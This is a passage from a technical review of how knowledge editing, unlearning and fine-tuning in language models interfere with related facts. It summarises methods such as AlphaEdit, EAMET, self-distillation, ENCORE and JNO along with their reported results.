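But a drop in accuracy is harder to see near 100%. In people, accuracy fell from 68% to 55%, a drop of about 0.55 in log-odds. The same drop in log-odds would lower the model's accuracy by only 1.7 points, from 97.5% to 95.8%. The control could therefore have had an effect as strong as the human one that barely changed its score. The right answers might also have become less probable while still ranking first.

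The practice may also have been weak, because the model already knew these facts reliably and further training probably had little to strengthen. In the 1994 experiment, by contrast, practice raised recall 25 points above the baseline.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could build the three item types into a model's training. They might invent 200 towns and teach the model six facts about each, such as the mayor, the river and the main crop. They would stop training when the model answers about 70% of the questions correctly, so that accuracy could still rise or fall. They would then train it further on three of the six facts about each of 100 of the towns.

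The other three facts about those towns would be the unpractised relatives, and the remaining 100 towns would provide the baseline. The experiment should use several copies of the model, rotating the practised facts and towns among them. If the relatives ended below the baseline, the weights would show the equivalent of retrieval-induced forgetting.

Practice could also lower performance on the baseline items. Murayama and colleagues cite the suggestion that practice in people also suppresses words from unpractised categories, which would make retrieval-induced forgetting look smaller. Training another copy of the model on unrelated text for the same number of steps would help to detect this.

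Each question should ask for one particular fact about a town. If researchers asked the model to name any fact, strengthening the practised answer would automatically leave less probability for the others. The score should include the probability of the right answer as well as whether it ranked first.

Three variations would separate the explanations:

- **New cues.** The researchers could identify a town by its location instead of its name. Forgetting that remained would suggest a change to the stored fact or to something that both cues use.
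- **Recall and restudy.** One copy could train on complete statements of the facts. Another could answer questions and receive updates only for the answers it gave, with right answers becoming more probable and wrong ones less so. The comparison would be fair only if both copies improved equally on the practised facts.
- **Strong and weak competitors.** Some of the unpractised facts could appear more often in the original training. Both the inhibition account and the training calculation predict greater harm to strong competitors, at least when they come up as wrong answers during practice.

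To test whether the psychological theory adds anything, the researchers should also measure how much the facts' keys overlap before practice. Full gradients would be an unfair comparison because they predict any sufficiently small change in the model, whatever its cause. The theory would add something if recall harmed related facts more than restudy did, when both produced equal gains on the practised facts and the keys overlapped equally.

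## Do repairs aimed at interference work, and what do they leave unsolved?

Repairs aimed at interference reduce leaks, but most leave much of the damage in place. The most effective repair for fine-tuning limits changes to the model's answers rather than directly separating the facts. Reducing overlap would not fix some other failures, such as one caused by a flaw in ROME's code.

### Steering edits away from preserved facts

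AlphaEdit changes the weights only in directions that the keys of preserved facts do not use. To find these directions, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They then compute a projection P, which removes the part of any vector that lies in directions the preserved keys use. For a single edit, leaving out a penalty on large changes, the change to the weights is

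Δ = r(Pkₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀPkₑ)

where kₑ is the edited key and r is the change in output that the edit needs. For every preserved key k₀, Pk₀ is zero, so the output for that key stays the same. In a series of edits, another penalty discourages changes to the outputs for earlier edits.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the preserved facts use only the first two. If the edited key is (0.6, 0, 0.8), AlphaEdit's projection keeps only the third entry. A preserved fact with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0) would receive 36% of the change from an edit without projection or whitening, but receives none from AlphaEdit. A neighbouring fact that was missing from the Wikipedia sample and has the key (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) would receive 74% of the change without projection. It still receives 60% with projection, because its key uses the third neuron.

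The guarantee is also approximate for the sampled facts. The 100,000 keys far outnumber the neurons in a feed-forward block, so they leave hardly any direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the keys' activity along it is below a small cut-off.

The experiment used 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of neighbourhood prompts on which the model still preferred the correct answer.

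| Model | No edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-J | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did between a third and three-fifths less damage than MEMIT. Its edits were also more reliable, with 98.9% efficacy in Llama 3 compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But Llama 3 still lost more than 21 points on neighbouring facts, so AlphaEdit's projection protects general knowledge better than it protects the facts closest to an edit.

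Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores and then made a longer series of edits. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48% to 49% in all four models they tested, and the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were also close to 50%. Each test compares two answers, so a model that chose at random would score about the same.

However, GPT-J's efficacy had recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and Llama 3 8B's had risen to 69.4%. Further edits should not repair a ruined model, and GPT-J's scores on general language tasks had declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may come from a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score, which fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, is better evidence of lasting damage.

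AlphaEdit also worked well in Qwen2.5-3B but failed in Gemma-2-2B, where efficacy reached only 45% and the neighbourhood score fell from 86% to 55%. Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward block, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this caused the failure. The rest of the model would then receive a different value from the one AlphaEdit computed.

### Making overlapping edits compatible

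EAMET, which Dai and colleagues designed for large batches of edits, leaves the keys unchanged. It searches for new values so that edits with similar keys also need similar changes in output. This is possible because many different values can make a model give the same answer, such as "Paris".

The benefit is easiest to see with two edits that share a key. MEMIT's layer returns roughly the average of the two requested changes. If these changes have equal length and are at right angles, each edit gets only half of the change it needs in its own direction. If their cosine is instead 0.8, each gets (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. On Osgood's surface, similar cues likewise do less harm when their responses are also similar.

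For each edit, EAMET searches for a requested change whose cosines with the earlier changes match the cosines between the corresponding keys. It penalises mismatches, with an extra penalty for the edits whose keys are closest. Dai and colleagues report about 90% efficacy with 10,000 edits across six models. On average, EAMET outperformed existing methods by 14% on CounterFact and 8% on zsRE. The test was stricter than usual because the model had to produce the new answer, not just assign it a higher probability than the old one.

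The evidence that misalignment causes the failures is mixed. When MEMIT made 1,000 edits instead of 200, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 86.8%, while the average misalignment per edit rose from about 0.40 to 0.55. In DeepSeek-7B, misalignment rose from 0.34 to 0.56, but accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%. Misalignment therefore doesn't explain why accuracy fell much more in Llama-2-7B.

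The misalignment measure did better at distinguishing edits within one model. Dai and colleagues made 200 edits to Llama-2-7B and put 50 tokens of other text before each test prompt. The model answered correctly 90% of the time for the ten least misaligned edits and 45% for the ten most misaligned.

### Giving the nearest facts more practice

In unlearning, the retained facts closest to the forget set usually suffer most, so it makes sense to train on them more often. Xu and colleagues rank the retained examples by their distance from the forget set and give each one a sampling weight of

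w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank/n)

where n is the number of examples that receive extra weight and β sets how much they receive. With β = 1 and n = 200, the nearest example is almost twice as likely to appear in training as a distant one, and the hundredth is 1.5 times as likely.

Xu and colleagues added this sampling to an unlearning method that rewards the model for withholding the forgotten facts and for answering retained questions. They tried it with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on neighbouring facts, out of 100.

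| Version | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| RULE, the earlier method they built on | 61.4 | 71.9 |
| New method without neighbour sampling | 61.6 | 65.3 |
| New method with neighbour sampling | 67.7 | 71.1 |

Sampling recovered about a quarter of the lost score in both cases, and forgetting hardly changed. But with GRPO it only offset damage from other parts of the new method, and the result was slightly below RULE's. This repair also leaves the overlap in place and relies on practice to counteract the damage.

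A repair can even help by moving forgotten material closer to retained material. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) moved the activity for hazardous text towards nearby patterns of activity from retained text, whereas RMU pushes it in a random direction. They then tested the model on harmless questions placed after a question about hazardous knowledge.

| Method | Ordinary MMLU questions | Same kind of questions after hazardous content |
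|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4 | 29.4 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 43.0 |

In one example, a model unlearned with RMU could identify chlorophyll as what makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the prompt opened with a passage about biosecurity. The RA² model answered correctly even with that passage. The direction in which unlearning moves the forgotten material therefore matters, and moving it farther from retained material is not always better. RA² still lost almost 14 points, though the distracting text itself may have caused some of that loss.

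### Limiting changes to the answers

Self-distillation did far more to reduce the damage from fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format. They kept a frozen copy of this model as a teacher and continued training the original on both known and new facts. The new loss was

loss = prediction error + λ × difference from the teacher's probabilities

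with λ set to 1. The difference covers every token in the training examples, so the method needs no access to the data from which the model first learned its facts.

They compared self-distillation with four ways of restricting the weights. Weight decay shrinks them, and an L2 penalty keeps them close to an earlier version. EWC more strongly penalizes changes to weights that seem important for known facts, and LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, with each restriction at its best setting. Accuracy on held-out known facts had peaked at about 93%.

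| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on the held-out facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. EWC was at a disadvantage because Kaplan and colleagues didn't have the original training data and had to estimate which weights were important from a sample of known facts.

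The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models finished 2 to 3 points below a control trained only on known facts when they used self-distillation, and 11 to 12 points below it with ordinary fine-tuning. When the smaller model was trained on general instructions from Alpaca, its factual accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. It also followed instructions slightly better with self-distillation.

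The contrast suggests that the direction of a weight change matters more than its size. If two facts have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a weight change along (1, 0) affects the second fact 60% as much as the first. An equally large change along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't affect the second. A penalty on size treats these changes alike, whereas self-distillation penalises changes that alter the model's answers.

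Self-distillation may also help because its training target is less extreme. Ordinary fine-tuning on "Space Needle, Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" until it is close to 100%. If we ignore a setting that sharpens the probabilities, the loss in self-distillation is lowest halfway between the new answer and the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave "Seattle" 80% and "Paris" 1%, training would settle at 40% for "Seattle" and 50.5% for "Paris". "Paris" would then be the most likely answer, so the fact would count as learned, but the updates that also affect similar facts would end much sooner than in ordinary fine-tuning.

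Both explanations fit the interference account, in which damage depends on the size of the update as well as the overlap between keys. The changes inside the model fit it too. When the model learned 10,000 invented city names, ordinary fine-tuning shifted its vectors for known places by about 11%. Self-distillation shifted them by about 5%, no more than learning random identifiers did. With an L2 penalty, the model still lost about 10 points on known places, as many as with ordinary fine-tuning.

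### Did interference theory help to design a repair?

Diffusion models create images by starting from noise and removing it in many steps, guided by a text prompt. *I-CARE* (2026) notes that even small weight changes can spread through these steps and alter unrelated visual concepts. For example, removing one artist's style could affect other styles.

In 2026, *Forgetting is Competition* introduced SurgUn, an unlearning method for image-generation models. Motivated by retroactive interference, SurgUn deliberately makes new learning compete with one visual concept while trying to preserve everything else. The paper reports precise removal in Stable Diffusion v1.5, the larger SDXL, and SANA, which has a transformer-based design.

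Two earlier unlearning methods also used a new response to displace an old one, and neither depends on a theory of human memory. Eldan and Russinovich trained a language model on neutral substitutes for Harry Potter terms, and Maini and colleagues tested training on "I don't know" answers.

SurgUn's version of the theory is also too broad to predict much. It allows new memories to overwrite old ones, suppress them or block access to them, and psychologists spent decades trying to tell these possibilities apart. A relearning test could help show whether SurgUn overwrites a concept or only blocks access to it. Successful removal alone is consistent with either, and the geometry of shared weights can also explain it.

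A narrower theory would have been more useful, such as McGeoch's, which implies that competition leaves the old memory intact rather than erasing it. Consistent with this, models trained to refuse or say "I don't know" in the experiments on invented authors recovered the old names especially easily. On the evidence so far, psychology gave SurgUn a motivation and a name. It would have contributed more if it had helped the designers choose a replacement concept that worked better than one chosen by internal similarity.

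### Collapse and growing weights

A single ROME edit can make a model useless, even for text unrelated to the edited fact. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced this collapse to the way the original code handled keys.

In one part of ROME's formula, the code used the subject's key averaged over several opening texts. In another part, it used the key from a prompt with no opening text. The formula divides by a measure of how well these two keys match. If the subject is the first token of the prompt, the keys can differ so much that the divisor is close to zero. A divisor of 0.01 instead of 1 makes the weight change 100 times as large.

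Using the same kind of key throughout prevented the collapse. This fix changed neither the facts nor their overlap with other knowledge, so interference between similar facts could not have been the cause. Wang and colleagues found that 200 ROME edits damaged similar and dissimilar facts alike, and inconsistent keys may have contributed to that damage too.

Long series of edits create another problem, because the edited matrices keep growing. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that this growth gives the edited layers too much influence over the output. These layers can outweigh the others, which could damage even facts whose keys barely overlap with any edited key.

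The ENCORE method limits the growth of the edited matrices and stops the search for each new value early. It made 10,000 edits in sequence without lowering performance on other tasks, which suggests that interference between facts does not make collapse inevitable. But ENCORE changes two things at once, and a smaller weight change also causes less interference. A cleaner way to test the effect of matrix growth would be to make the same edits in two copies of a model and regularly shrink the edited matrices in one copy to their original size.

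Weight growth could also help explain AlphaEdit's decline over long series of edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the method runs out of free directions, but they did not measure the size of the weights. The fine-tuning results do not rule out growth as a cause, because a penalty on weight change may do little in one round of training and still matter over thousands of edits.

### Forgetting the task instead of the facts

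A model can also score badly on old facts because it has stopped responding properly to the questions. Zheng, Cai and colleagues called this "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it on questions about new people. Its accuracy on the original people fell sharply during the first steps of this later training. But after brief training on questions about some of the original people, the model could answer questions about the others again.

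The retraining data did not contain the facts that returned, so the model must have kept them. Unlearned author names returned in a similar way. Testing whether facts return after retraining on other questions is therefore a good way to tell whether a model has lost a fact or only its way of answering.

The damage that Kaplan and colleagues found does not seem to come from the model forgetting how to answer this kind of question. At the end of ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 99% of the known questions in its training data but only 78% of the held-out known questions, even though both sets had the same format and covered the same relations.

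Their control run also produced a different kind of loss, which interference from new facts cannot explain because the run contained none. Accuracy on facts the model had known only weakly fell from about 16% to below 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts makes the model rely on a form of retrieval that does not work for weakly stored ones.

This also resembles retrieval-induced forgetting, since practising some facts made others with the same relations harder to retrieve. But the control did not include unpractised relations as a baseline, so a general effect of training could have caused the same loss.

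### Edits that fail in multi-hop questions

An edited model may have every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with ROME edits to GPT-J in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. In one example, the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, so the model should then place the world's tallest building in France.

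After the first fact was edited in layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of questions about that fact and 90.8% about the second fact, so it must have answered both correctly in at least 83% of cases. But it correctly answered only 28.3% of the questions that required it to combine the two facts, so damage to the second fact cannot explain most of these failures.

The better layer to edit depended on which fact the edit changed. A model answering such a question internally needs to find the first fact early enough for later layers to use it. When the edit changed the first fact, the model answered 28.3% of the combined questions with an edit in layer 5, but only 3.3% with one in layer 20. When the edit changed the second fact, the model answered 3.9% with an edit in layer 5 and 10.0% with one in layer 20, even though edits in layer 20 were much less reliable when the researchers reworded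 the question.

Competition between answers also contributed. After an edit in layer 5, the model often gave the intermediate answer, "Eiffel Tower", instead of going on to "France". When He and colleagues blocked the intermediate answer, correct answers rose from 85 to 121. Blocking it in the unedited model raised them only from 121 to 125. Making the stored facts overlap less would not necessarily remove this interference, which occurs when the model answers.

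The prompts encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. A model that first writes "the Eiffel Tower" and then generates the tower's location could avoid the problem of layer order, although an edit that is too strong might still dominate the answer.

### Does protecting neighbours block wanted changes?

The overlap between keys that spreads damage also lets an edit carry over to new wording and related facts. In GPT-J, He et al. found that the average similarity between keys for original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25, and that edits in later layers worked less well on reworded questions. A repair that makes keys more distinct could therefore bring back the old answer on reworded questions.

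To make edits more useful in combined questions, He and colleagues copied each edit into several layers. The figures below for combined questions are averages over edits to the first fact and edits to the second. The neighbourhood scores come from 100 CounterFact edits.

| Edited layers | Combined questions answered | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.1% | 76.3 |
| 5, 10 and 20 | 20.2% | 50.8 |
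| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 31.6% | 17.0 |

In this experiment, editing six layers nearly doubled the success rate on combined questions. But the neighbourhood score fell by 59 points, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

The trade-off can be smaller with other methods. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measured both kinds of change in GPT-J, using edits from RippleEdits. The first column of figures shows how many facts that should have changed did so, and the second shows how many correct answers that should have stayed the same became wrong.

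| Method | Wanted changes made | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit made more of the wanted changes than MEMIT but also did more damage, which fits a trade-off. Its projection is designed to protect facts, but those facts are general knowledge from Wikipedia, while this test concentrates on facts close to the edit. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to include related facts in the edit, did better than the other three methods on both measures.

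The paper's own method, JNO, also improved both. It computes the new values for an edit and its consequences together. One penalty limits changes when an edited key is close to the key of a fact that should stay the same. Another discourages giving very different new values to edited facts with similar keys. In Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical consequences of the edit and 72.4% on other facts about the subject that should not change. AlphaEdit, given the same lists of related facts, scored 60.5% and 55.7%.

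Removing each penalty in turn showed that preserving nearby facts and producing the wanted consequences are partly separate goals. Removing the penalty that protects nearby facts lowered the two preservation scores by 16 and 19 points, but lowered the three scores for wanted consequences by less than 2. Removing the penalty that coordinates the edited facts lowered the consequence scores by about 11 points and the preservation scores by 4 to 5.

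JNO can separate the related facts that should change from those that should stay the same because its instructions list both. The overlap between keys does not provide this information, since ROME uses the same key for the Space Needle's country and its opening year.
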